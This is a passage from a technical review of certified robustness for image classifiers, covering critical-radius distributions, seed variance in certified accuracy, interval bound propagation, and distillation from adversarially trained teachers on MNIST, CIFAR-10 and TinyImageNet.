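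A time-out also doesn't show whether the critical radius is above or below the radius tested. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran two calls at once at different radii and cancelled one whenever the other's result made it redundant. They searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 and allowed an hour per call. Eight calls per image should be enough when they run one at a time, but time-outs and memory failures raised the average to 12.7. Running two at once lowered the average to 11.8 calls and cut the average wait per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9, but used about 25% more processor time.

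An incomplete verifier makes the same search much faster but finds smaller radii. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, compared both kinds of verifier on a digit network with about 100 neurons. A call to the complete verifier took 11 seconds on average, and a call to the incomplete one took less than a second. The radius found by the incomplete verifier was between 44% and 100% of the exact radius, except on some images for which it could prove nothing.

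### From critical radii to the certification curve

Let F(ε) be the share of correctly classified images whose critical radius is below ε. This is the cumulative distribution of the critical radii. If A is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, then

certified accuracy at ε = A · (1 − F(ε)).

If five correctly classified images have critical radii 0.013, 0.021, 0.035, 0.047 and 0.081, two of them fall below 0.03, so 1 − F(0.03) is 60%. If the test set also contains one misclassified image, A is 5/6 and certified accuracy at 0.03 is 50%. Bosman and colleagues leave out misclassified images, so their curves equal 1 − F and start at 100% for every network.

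The main experiment covered 12 fully connected MNIST networks with about 100 to 3,000 neurons, all with ordinary training. It used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. The search worked well. In only 2.6% of cases, a verifier call went unanswered at a radius between the largest one proved robust and the smallest one with a known adversarial example.

The curves of different networks can cross. The table compares two of the networks on the training images that each classified correctly.

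| Network | Critical radius at least 0.012 | Critical radius at least 0.04 | Mean critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 neurons | 100% | 49% | 0.042 |
| about 3,000 neurons | 93% | 66% | 0.073 |

The smaller network certifies more images at a radius of 0.012, which many verification studies use, but the larger one certifies considerably more at 0.04. The order is the same when misclassified images count as failures. The smaller network then certifies about 99% of all 100 images at 0.012 and 49% at 0.04, while the larger certifies about 86% and 61%. Testing only one of these radii would therefore give a misleading ranking, even though the measured percentages would be correct.

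Networks also differ in which images have small critical radii. Between pairs of networks, the rank correlation of critical radii on test images averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72, where 1 would mean that the images have the same order for both networks. An image close to one network's decision boundary may therefore be far from another's, even when both were trained on the same data.

### The shape of the distribution

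For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. With this distribution, the certification curve stays high at small radii, drops steeply, and ends in a long tail of very robust images. One network had a mean critical radius of 0.072 on training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. For a log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the curve is at 83% at radius 0.04, 50% at 0.064, 18% at 0.1 and 4% at 0.15.

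Liu and colleagues had earlier reported that the radii followed a normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve, for 25 of 34 networks. They used the smaller radii from an incomplete verifier, so their result and the log-normal result of Bosman and colleagues concern different quantities. In both studies, the tests failed to reject the proposed distribution, which does not show that it is correct. When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 more images on five networks, the log-normal fit no longer passed the test. They think the test is too strict for large samples of rounded values, but a larger sample also makes a real departure from a log-normal distribution easier to detect.

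The fit looks least reliable for the most fragile images. The log-normal distribution in the example puts about one image in 10,000 below radius 0.01, yet the lowest radius recorded among that network's 95 images was 0.003. A time-out may have lowered that value. Bosman and colleagues used a test that measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves, so one or two outlying images hardly affect the result. Extrapolating the fitted curve to very small radii could therefore overstate how many images are safe there.

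Critical radii did not differ significantly between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. The radii of training images may therefore be a fair guide to those of new images from the same source, at least on MNIST.

### Critical radii after adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues then applied adversarial training to two of the architectures. One version used a single-step attack with radius 0.2, and the other a multi-step attack with radius 0.3.

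| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean critical radius | Images with an unanswered call near the critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500 neurons | ordinary | 76% | 0.03 | 5% |
| about 500 neurons | single-step attack | 91% | 0.17 | 31% |
| about 500 neurons | multi-step attack | 80% | 0.27 | 35% |
| about 3,000 neurons | ordinary | 94% | 0.07 | 19% |
| about 3,000 neurons | single-step attack | 98% | 0.22 | 36% |
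| about 3,000 neurons | multi-step attack | 78% | 0.29 | 31% |

On these small networks, adversarial training provably raised the mean critical radius three- to ninefold, to roughly the radius of the attack used in training. Radii increased across the whole distribution, not only for the most fragile images. On test images, the radii passed the log-normal test for both ordinarily trained networks but for none of the four adversarially trained ones. A network for classifying traffic signs showed the reverse pattern, so there is no general rule about the distribution's shape.

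Verification became harder as the networks became more robust. For the smaller network, the number of time-outs rose from 3 to 209 with single-step training and to 178 with multi-step training. Bosman and colleagues attribute the time-outs to the difficulty of queries near the critical radius. This is consistent with solve times peaking there, but bisection also makes most of its queries near that radius.

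The method often failed on larger networks. For most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, α,β-CROWN returned no answer at any radius for 47% to 62% of the images. The verification gap averaged 0.037 on a convolutional MNIST network trained with a multi-step attack, compared with 0.006 on the same architecture trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training.

### Ten networks that differ in their random seed

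Bosman and colleagues studied one trained copy of each network, so they could not separate the architecture's effect on a curve from chance. Le and Cao trained ten copies of a four-layer residual network on MNIST with different seeds. They used no robustness method and stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query.

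Le and Cao repeated the experiment on Mars Frost, a dataset of images of the Martian surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The network decides whether an image shows frost, and training stopped at 84% accuracy. For both datasets, they also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
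|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.42 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.46 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.58 |
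| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The ten MNIST networks are almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because training stopped at a fixed accuracy. Their certified shares vary much more, and the gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points.

Le and Cao count a prediction as robust if it stays the same, whether or not it is correct. About one in six predictions on Mars Frost is wrong, so the certified shares there may be higher than certified accuracy would be.

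### Why the spread is largest where the curve is steepest

Suppose one network's certified share falls in a straight line from 100% at radius 0.006 to zero at 0.008, and a second network has the same curve with every critical radius larger by 0.0005. At radius 0.007 the first network certifies 50% of images and the second 75%. At 0.005 both certify every image, and at 0.009 neither certifies any. The 0.0005 difference noticeably changes the certified share only where many images have critical radii close to the one tested.

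A small shift in the critical radii changes the certified share by about the shift times the slope of the curve. Le and Cao's average MNIST curve falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 of radius, so a typical shift of 0.001 between seeds would be enough to produce a standard deviation near 29 points. That shift is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 colour scale. On Mars Frost, too, the largest standard deviation comes at the end of the steepest part of the measured curve, at a radius of 0.0009.

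Comparing the halves helps separate a shift of the whole curve from luck with individual images. If each image's result varied independently from seed to seed, the standard deviation over 100 images could be at most 5 points. The MNIST figures are four to six times that, and seeds that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, so the seed must move the whole curve. On Mars Frost, five of the six standard deviations are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so much of the variation could come from individual borderline images. The Mars Frost correlations are also very imprecise. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8.

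It is unclear how much of the MNIST spread reflects differences in robustness. Le and Cao count the images proved robust, but they do not separate the remaining images into those with adversarial examples and those on which the verifier ran out of time. Their networks lose most of their certificates by radius 0.008, while two convolutional MNIST networks with standard training in Bosman and colleagues' study had mean critical radii of about 0.13. Part of this difference may come from units, because Le and Cao rescale their inputs and do not state whether the radius applies before or after rescaling. The architectures also differ. But some seeds may have produced networks that are as robust as the others and harder to verify.

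### Whether seed variance undermines published gains

Le and Cao list 11 papers that report improvements of 2.0 to 9.9 percentage points in certified robustness without confidence intervals. Their own standard deviations reach 28.9 points on MNIST and 11.8 on Mars Frost, so they conclude that the published gains are "likely unconvincing".

Assessing this claim requires two different measures of variation. A *standard deviation* describes how far individual training runs typically lie from their average, and more runs do not make it systematically smaller. A *95% confidence interval* describes the uncertainty about the average itself, and it narrows as the number of runs grows. Its usual half-width is

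t · s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation, n the number of runs, and t a factor that depends on n. For six runs, t/√n is about 1.05, so the half-width happens to be almost equal to the standard deviation. For ten runs it is about 0.72 times the standard deviation. Le and Cao's MNIST average at radius 0.007 is therefore 54.3% with an interval of about ±21 points.

De Palma trained CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, six times per method, and verified them on all 10,000 test images. The 95% intervals for certified accuracy ranged from ±0.24 to ±0.50 points, which implies standard deviations of about the same size. The 2025 paper *Compression Aware Certified Training* reports a somewhat larger standard deviation of 0.94 points over three runs of SABR, another certified-training method, at radius 8/255. All of these values are far below the 28.9 points that Le and Cao measured.

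A likely reason is that ordinary training optimizes accuracy but, unlike certified training, does not directly influence critical radii, so two equally accurate networks can have very different ones. De Palma's test set is also 100 times as large, which reduces the effect of chance variation between images. The experiments differ in dataset, architecture and radius too, so they do not show how much each factor contributes.

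Other evidence also suggests that certified training gives fairly stable results. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified-training methods, used three seeds per method and found that most of its improvements over earlier published values exceeded three standard deviations. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained several published configurations in new code and found negligible differences from the original results. Results from training for randomized smoothing also vary little. In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), one method's average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over five seeds.

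Le and Cao's statistical argument has its own weaknesses. Their Mars Frost comparison uses the largest of six standard deviations, but the other five are at most 6.3 points, which is less than several of the gains they list. They also compare gains with a standard deviation, when they should use the standard error of the difference between the two averages. For n runs of each method with equal standard deviation s, this is s · √(2/n). With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and six runs each, the standard error is 0.29 points, so a gain of one point would be convincing. With a standard deviation of 28.9 points and ten runs each, it is 12.9 points, so even a gain of ten points could be due to chance.

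Published gains of two points or more are thus mostly too large to be explained by seed variance, if the networks vary between seeds as De Palma's do. Smaller gains need repeated runs. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, the new method certifies 34.74% at one compression setting and SABR certifies 34.52%, with standard deviations of about one point. Three runs are too few to establish a difference of 0.22 points, although the paper attributes its improvements to the method rather than to random variation.

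### Choosing the best seed

A certificate applies to one particular trained network, so a developer may reasonably train ten and deploy the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting tuned on the test set. They are right if the developer uses the same images to choose the network and to report its certified accuracy, because the chosen network will have been partly lucky on those images. Using different images for the two steps avoids the problem. In the MNIST experiment, the seeds that did best on one half kept almost all of their advantage on the other.

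Published results sometimes include this kind of luck. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) repeated the interval training of its MNIST networks with ten seeds, and the results in its main comparison, 74% and 86.8%, were the best of the ten. It had tuned the training settings on that seed. De Palma tuned directly on the evaluation images, which is common practice in the field. Confidence intervals over seeds do not correct for this, since every run uses the settings that suited those images.

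### What to report with a certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is easiest to interpret alongside results for several radii and seeds, the number of test images and the time limit. Each of the three main studies in this section covers some of these well.

| Study | Radii per network | Training runs per method | Test images | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosman and colleagues | up to 200 | 1 | 100 | 1 hour per query |
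| Le and Cao | 3 or 6 | 10 | 100 | 5 minutes per query |
| De Palma, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 4 or 6 | 10,000 | 10 minutes per image |

Results at several radii show whether two curves cross and how steep they are near the radius of interest. If a curve is steep there, a comparison at that radius alone may not hold at nearby radii. Authors should also state the norm and whether the radius applies before or after input rescaling.

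The most useful way to report variation across seeds is to list the result of every run. A report with room only for an average and a ± value should specify whether that value is a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and how many runs it covers. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) repeats a single benchmark three more times to indicate the variability, which takes less compute than repeating every benchmark.

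The number of test images limits how precisely even a single network's certified rate can be estimated. If a network certifies half of a random sample, the 95% interval for its rate on the population the sample came from is about ±10 percentage points with 100 images, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. This uncertainty is separate from seed variance, and retraining does not reduce it.

The time limit should come with the hardware, the share of images left undecided and, as in De Palma's results, the accuracy under attack.

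Meeting all of these standards with exact verification takes a lot of computation. Bosman and colleagues spent about 3.5 processor hours per image on small MNIST networks, so a full curve over 10,000 images would take roughly 35,000 processor hours for each network and seed. A practical compromise is to verify many images at a few radii and measure critical radii on a smaller random sample.

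## Adversarially trained networks compared with certifiably trained ones

Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the critical radii of the small digit classifiers they tested but also made them harder to verify. On larger networks, a verifier may certify almost no inputs even though most attacks fail. De Palma measured this gap by comparing adversarially trained networks with certifiably trained ones of the same architecture.

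### Teachers and students

All the networks compared are CNN-7s, seven-layer convolutional networks that are standard in research on certified training. De Palma trained them in pairs, each with a *teacher* and a *student*. The teacher trained on attacks found by ten steps of projected gradient descent. The student trained on a mixture of attacks and computed bounds, and also learned to imitate the teacher.

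De Palma measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. To certify an image, the verifier tried fast bounds and a quick attack, then ran branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Branch and bound is so slow on adversarially trained networks that the certified figures in the comparison cover only the first 500 test images. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. ImageNet64 contains ImageNet's images shrunk to the same size, in 1,000 classes.

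| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
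| ImageNet64, 1/255 | teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

The teachers are more accurate than the students on every dataset, both on unaltered images and under attack, but the students are proved robust on far more images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the verifier proved the teacher robust on only six of the 500 images.

The first 500 images are not always typical of the full set. The TinyImageNet student seems to have a higher certified accuracy than accuracy under attack, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. Its certified accuracy on all 10,000 images is 27.88%. For the ImageNet64 student, the comparison is skewed the other way, and certified accuracy on the full set is 13.96%. On CIFAR-10, the two figures differ by less than 0.3 points, so the comparison there is more reliable.

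The TinyImageNet teacher's 17.4% shows that adversarial training does not always produce an unverifiable network. The smaller radius cannot be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet64 teacher has no certificates at the same radius. L1 regularization may also have helped, since it made an adversarially trained network much easier to verify in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. De Palma's L1 coefficient for the TinyImageNet teacher was five times the one for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and ten times the one for the other two teachers. But the TinyImageNet teacher also trained for more than three times as long as the others, and De Palma did not test these differences separately.

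### Why 1.2% does not show that the teacher is fragile

Certified accuracy counts an image as a failure if an attack succeeds on it or if the verifier runs out of time. The next table separates these cases for CIFAR-10. The students' certified accuracy covers all 10,000 images, while the teachers' proved and undecided shares are estimates from the 500-image sample.

| ℓ∞ radius | Network | Misclassified unaltered | Changed by an attack | Undecided | Proved robust |
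|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher | 11.8% | 15.0% | 72.1% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | student | 18.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 64.6% |
| 8/255 | teacher | 21.8% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | student | 44.9% | 18.3% | 1.3% | 35.5% |

At 2/255, about 72% of images are undecided for the teacher. Its true robust accuracy could be from about 1% to 73%, while the student's lies between 64.6% and 70.7%, so either network could be the more robust one.

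The CIFAR-10 teacher's true robust accuracy is probably much nearer the top of its range than the bottom. When Tjeng and colleagues verified a small adversarially trained MNIST network, they found that most of the images that survived attacks were robust. The same may not hold for the CIFAR-10 teacher, since attacks can miss adversarial examples.

The student is clearly the better network for someone who needs a guarantee. The teacher is better for someone who only needs to resist known attacks, and it is also more accurate on unaltered images.

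### Interval bound propagation

Most current certified training relies on *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and its inputs lie in intervals with centres c and radii r. Its outputs then lie in intervals with

centre c′ = Wc + b and radius r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At the first layer, the centres are the original pixel values and every radius is ε. A ReLU unit turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). At the last layer, IBP gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival. If all these bounds are positive, the image is robust. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

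The formulas are exact for a single neuron in the first layer. For the earlier example, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, they give the true radius of 2ε + ε = 3ε. Errors appear in later layers because the intervals do not record which neurons rise and fall together.

Suppose two units both output x, which lies within ε of x₀, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. IBP gives each unit the centre x₀ and the radius ε. After the subtraction, the centre is x₀ − x₀ = 0 and the radius is |1|·ε + |−1|·ε = 2ε. The computed range runs from −2ε to 2ε because IBP allows one unit to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest.

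Errors like this can prevent a proof of robustness. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small network in which the correct class always leads by at least 0.3, but IBP's lower bound on that lead is −0.6, so IBP cannot prove that the network is robust even though it is.

The same problem would arise when comparing class scores. Suppose one score is 2h and another is h, with h between 1 and 3. Their separate intervals are 2 to 6 and 1 to 3, which would allow the first score to be as much as 1 below the second. But the first score actually exceeds the second by h, which is at least 1. De Palma's implementation therefore merges the subtraction of scores into the last layer before applying the interval formulas.

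### How training tightens the intervals

For networks without ReLU units, Mao and colleagues derived exactly how much IBP overestimates the output radii. With two layers and a radius of ε for every input value, the true output radii are |W₂W₁| ε, while IBP computes |W₂| |W₁| ε. IBP's radii can be larger because it takes absolute values before multiplying the weights, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

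Mao and colleagues define *tightness* as the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius. It is 1 when IBP is exact and 0 in the subtraction example. In a linear network with random starting weights, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, so IBP is almost useless on deep networks not trained for it.

Certified training changes this by computing the usual cross-entropy loss from the IBP bounds on the correct class's lead over each other class. The loss falls as these worst-case leads grow, so training can lower it by making the network's centre predictions more confident or by shrinking the intervals.

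The earlier example of two units that both output x shows how the intervals become tighter. If the next layer multiplies them by a and −b, its output is (a − b)x.

| a | b | Output | True radius | IBP radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | x | ε | 2ε | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | x | ε | 1.4ε | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | x | ε | ε | 1 |

All three rows compute the same function, so their ordinary and adversarial losses are identical. Their IBP losses differ because IBP penalises the part of the weights that cancels. IBP training therefore pushes b towards zero, but adversarial training does not. In experiments on ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues found that IBP training made the intervals almost exact, while training without IBP barely tightened them.

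### Why tight intervals cost ordinary accuracy

Removing the cancellation did not reduce accuracy in the last example, but it often does, because a network may need to subtract related features from each other to tell similar classes apart.

Mao and colleagues proved that a two-layer linear network must meet a restrictive condition for IBP to be exact. Each input can affect an output through several hidden units, and for every pair of input and output, all these effects must have the same sign. If no weight is zero, the signs for different outputs also constrain each other. For example, if the first output rises with both of two inputs and the second output rises with one of them, the second output must also rise with the other. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 when d is 10.

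Setting some weights to zero can avoid the restriction by sending conflicting effects through separate hidden units. This may be one reason wider networks help. Mao and colleagues found that increasing width improved the best certified accuracies, but increasing depth did not.

Real networks have ReLU units and do not need exact intervals, but plain IBP training still greatly lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the best published result De Palma lists for plain IBP training is 68.06% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.18% certified accuracy. The adversarially trained teacher reaches 88.23% on unaltered images. Mao and colleagues point out that high tightness is not necessary for robustness. A network can be robust while many of its effects cancel, and plain IBP training gives up such networks to make proofs easy.

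### Why tighter bounds have often trained worse

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* compared IBP with methods that have tighter bounds, which have existed for years, and found that the tighter methods made worse training losses, although one would expect better ones. Its tightness score is the area under the certification curve that each method produces for the same ordinarily trained MNIST network. The last column gives certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 after training a network with each method.

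| Bounding method | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP has the loosest bounds and the best result. (Its 86.8% is the best of ten seeds, but this is unlikely to explain a lead of 16 points over CROWN.)

For any fixed network, hBox certifies every image that IBP does. If training always found the best possible weights, hBox would therefore certify at least as many images as IBP. Its lower result must come from the training process, which adjusts the weights in small gradient steps.

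The paper offers two explanations for why these steps work badly with tighter bounds. One is that some of the losses are discontinuous. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output y, CROWN uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 when u is at most −l, and y ≥ z otherwise. If a tiny change in the weights extends the input range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the lowest output allowed drops from 0 to −1. The gradient does not reflect this jump. hBox and CROWN-IBP also have jumps.

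Other losses are continuous but very sensitive. They curve sharply as the weights change, so the gradient is a good guide only over very short distances. The IBP loss has neither problem. This account fits the results, but the properties are hard to test separately, because when the researchers modified a method to remove one problem, they often made another worse.

Mao and colleagues' results give another reason why the looseness of IBP intervals matters less than it might seem. The tightness scores are for a network that was not trained with IBP, and IBP training makes the intervals much tighter. After training, one can still use a much tighter verifier to prove robustness.

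### Losses that mix attacks with bounds

Adversarial training uses a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and IBP training uses an upper bound that is often far too high. Most of the best recent methods combine the two with a *mixing weight* α that ranges from 0 (adversarial training) to 1 (plain IBP training).

- **CC-IBP** averages the leads. It takes (1 − α) times the correct class's lead under attack plus α times the IBP lower bound on that lead, and computes the loss from the result.
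- **MTL-IBP** averages the losses. It takes (1 − α) times the loss under attack plus α times the IBP loss.
- **SABR** applies IBP to a smaller box of radius αε. It centres the box on an adversarial example, moved inwards if necessary so that the box fits inside the perturbation ball.

Suppose there are two classes, the correct class leads by 1 under attack, and IBP guarantees only that it trails by at most 3. The loss is 0.31 under attack and 3.05 for IBP. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the leads to −1, which gives a loss of 1.31, while MTL-IBP averages the losses to 1.68. With α = 0.01, the two losses are 0.32 and 0.34, close to that of pure adversarial training. A small weight can still have a large effect if the network's intervals are very loose. If the IBP bound were −1,000, the IBP loss would be about 1,000, and 1% of that is about 10, far more than the loss under attack.

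For α below 1, these losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The finished network's certificates are still valid, because they come from a verifier that runs after training.

The best mixing weight depends strongly on the radius. De Palma used the following values:

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
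| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

At small radii, training is mostly adversarial, with just enough IBP to keep the network verifiable. Branch and bound can then tighten the bounds that are still loose. At 8/255, the input intervals are four times as wide as at 2/255 and more neurons are likely to be unstable, so training probably has to do more to make the network verifiable.

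The verification times fit this explanation. De Palma estimates that certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about 20 hours for the CC-IBP network at 2/255 and less than two hours at 8/255. Verification is faster at the larger radius partly because the heavier mixing weight used there produces tighter intervals, and partly because the network misclassifies more images, which need no proof.

Reducing the weight too far makes a network unverifiable. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained TinyImageNet networks with eight weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, accuracy rose on unaltered images and under attack, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. A smaller weight can raise certified accuracy because a proof counts only if the network classifies the image correctly.

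Earlier work had often set the weight too high. For CC-IBP on TinyImageNet, De Palma reduced it from 0.01 to 0.003. The resulting network classified 41.28% of unaltered images correctly and certified 26.53%. The best network in the work that introduced CC-IBP had reached 38.71% and 26.18%.

Mixed losses help much more at small radii than at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP certifies 63.50% of images, 7.3 points more than plain IBP, and is 11.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255, it certifies 35.42%, about half a point more than plain IBP, and is 5.5 points more accurate on unaltered images.

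Even that gain may come partly from better tuning. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes a search over many settings for each method, including the mixing weight, the training radius and the strength of the attack. At 8/255, plain IBP and CROWN-IBP remained among the best choices for high ordinary accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP had modestly higher certified accuracy. At smaller radii, SABR generally had the highest ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. The study also found that tuning on the test images inflates every method's results.

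### What students gain from adversarially trained teachers

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. De Palma adds it to CC-IBP and calls the result CC-Dist. The student learns to match both the correct labels and the teacher's *features*, the values that feed into the last layer.

The teacher computes its features on each unaltered training image. The student computes its features under attack and an IBP interval for each feature. CC-Dist shrinks this interval towards the value under attack, using the same mixing weight as the CC-IBP loss. It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the shrunken interval. This trains the student to keep its features close to the teacher's throughout the perturbation ball.

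The table compares averages over six training runs with and without distillation.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 69.03% → 70.62% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 36.06% → 36.40% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 30.00% → 32.30% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
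| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 16.75% → 18.35% | 13.56% → 14.12% |

Every improvement is larger than the uncertainty between runs, except at 8/255, where only the gain on unaltered images is larger. Distillation also improved MTL-IBP and SABR at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but it gave neither a clear benefit at 8/255.

The teacher's robustness matters even though almost none of it is provable. When De Palma replaced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teacher with an ordinarily trained one at 2/255, the student's accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP reaches without a teacher. Each type of teacher was tested with only one training run, but the difference is several times the usual variation between runs. The drop also suggests that the adversarially trained teacher's features are more stable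 than an ordinary network's.

A more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a residual network as the teacher, and it was more accurate than the CNN-7 teacher both on unaltered images and under attack. Its student, however, was about one point worse than the CNN-7 teacher's student in both ordinary and certified accuracy. The residual teacher had trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, so the cause could be either its architecture or its training.

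Melis and colleagues distil the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Their method, AD-CERT, uses the loss

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α · IBP loss,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The student learns to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the unaltered one.

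Melis and colleagues think this works partly because the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. Standard adversarial training can always reduce its loss by increasing the correct class's logit lead over the other classes. With distillation, if the teacher gives the correct class 90% and another class 5%, the loss is lowest when the student's logit lead over that class is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, and a larger lead increases the loss.

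In CIFAR-10 tests of distillation without IBP, a student that matched the teacher only on unaltered images lost most of the teacher's robustness. Its accuracy under attack was 30.72% at 2/255 and 0.52% at 8/255, compared with 72.41% and 42.48% for the teacher. A student that matched the teacher on attacked images kept nearly all of the robustness, with accuracies of 73.62% and 41.64%.

With IBP included, AD-CERT has slightly more certificates than CC-Dist and lower ordinary accuracy.

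| Data and ℓ∞ radius | AD-CERT: unaltered / certified | CC-Dist: unaltered / certified | CC-Dist retrained by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 81.04% / 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% / 35.84% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 54.32% / 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% / 28.19% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 43.79% / 23.57% |

Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own code, with the same teachers and settings as AD-CERT, and reported that AD-CERT's certified accuracy was up to 5.40 points higher. (One AD-CERT network reached 65.20% at 2/255.) But the retrained CC-Dist networks certify about one to five points less than De Palma's, so most of the reported advantage at the smaller radii seems to come from settings that suit AD-CERT better than CC-Dist. Against De Palma's own networks, the advantage is 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is too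 small to be sure of from single training runs.

### The accuracy cost at 2/255 and 8/255

Both sets of experiments compare each student with its own teacher, which directly measures how much accuracy is lost in making a network verifiable. The table shows this loss in percentage points.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | De Palma: unaltered | De Palma: under attack | Melis and colleagues: unaltered | Melis and colleagues: under attack |
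|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 3.40 | 1.87 | 6.72 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.68 | 2.55 | 9.46 | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.03 | 4.82 | 19.86 | 5.30 |

On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy on unaltered images is two to three and a half times as large at 8/255 as at 2/255. Melis and colleagues found a smaller drop at 8/255, but their teacher classified only 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.16% for De Palma's. The smaller drop therefore does not mean that their student is more accurate.

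Adversarially trained networks also lose ordinary accuracy as the radius grows, but much more slowly than certifiably trained ones. From 2/255 to 8/255, De Palma's adversarially trained teachers lose 10 points and the certifiably trained students lose 26. A likely cause of the students' larger drop is their heavier mixing weight at 8/255, which requires much tighter intervals.

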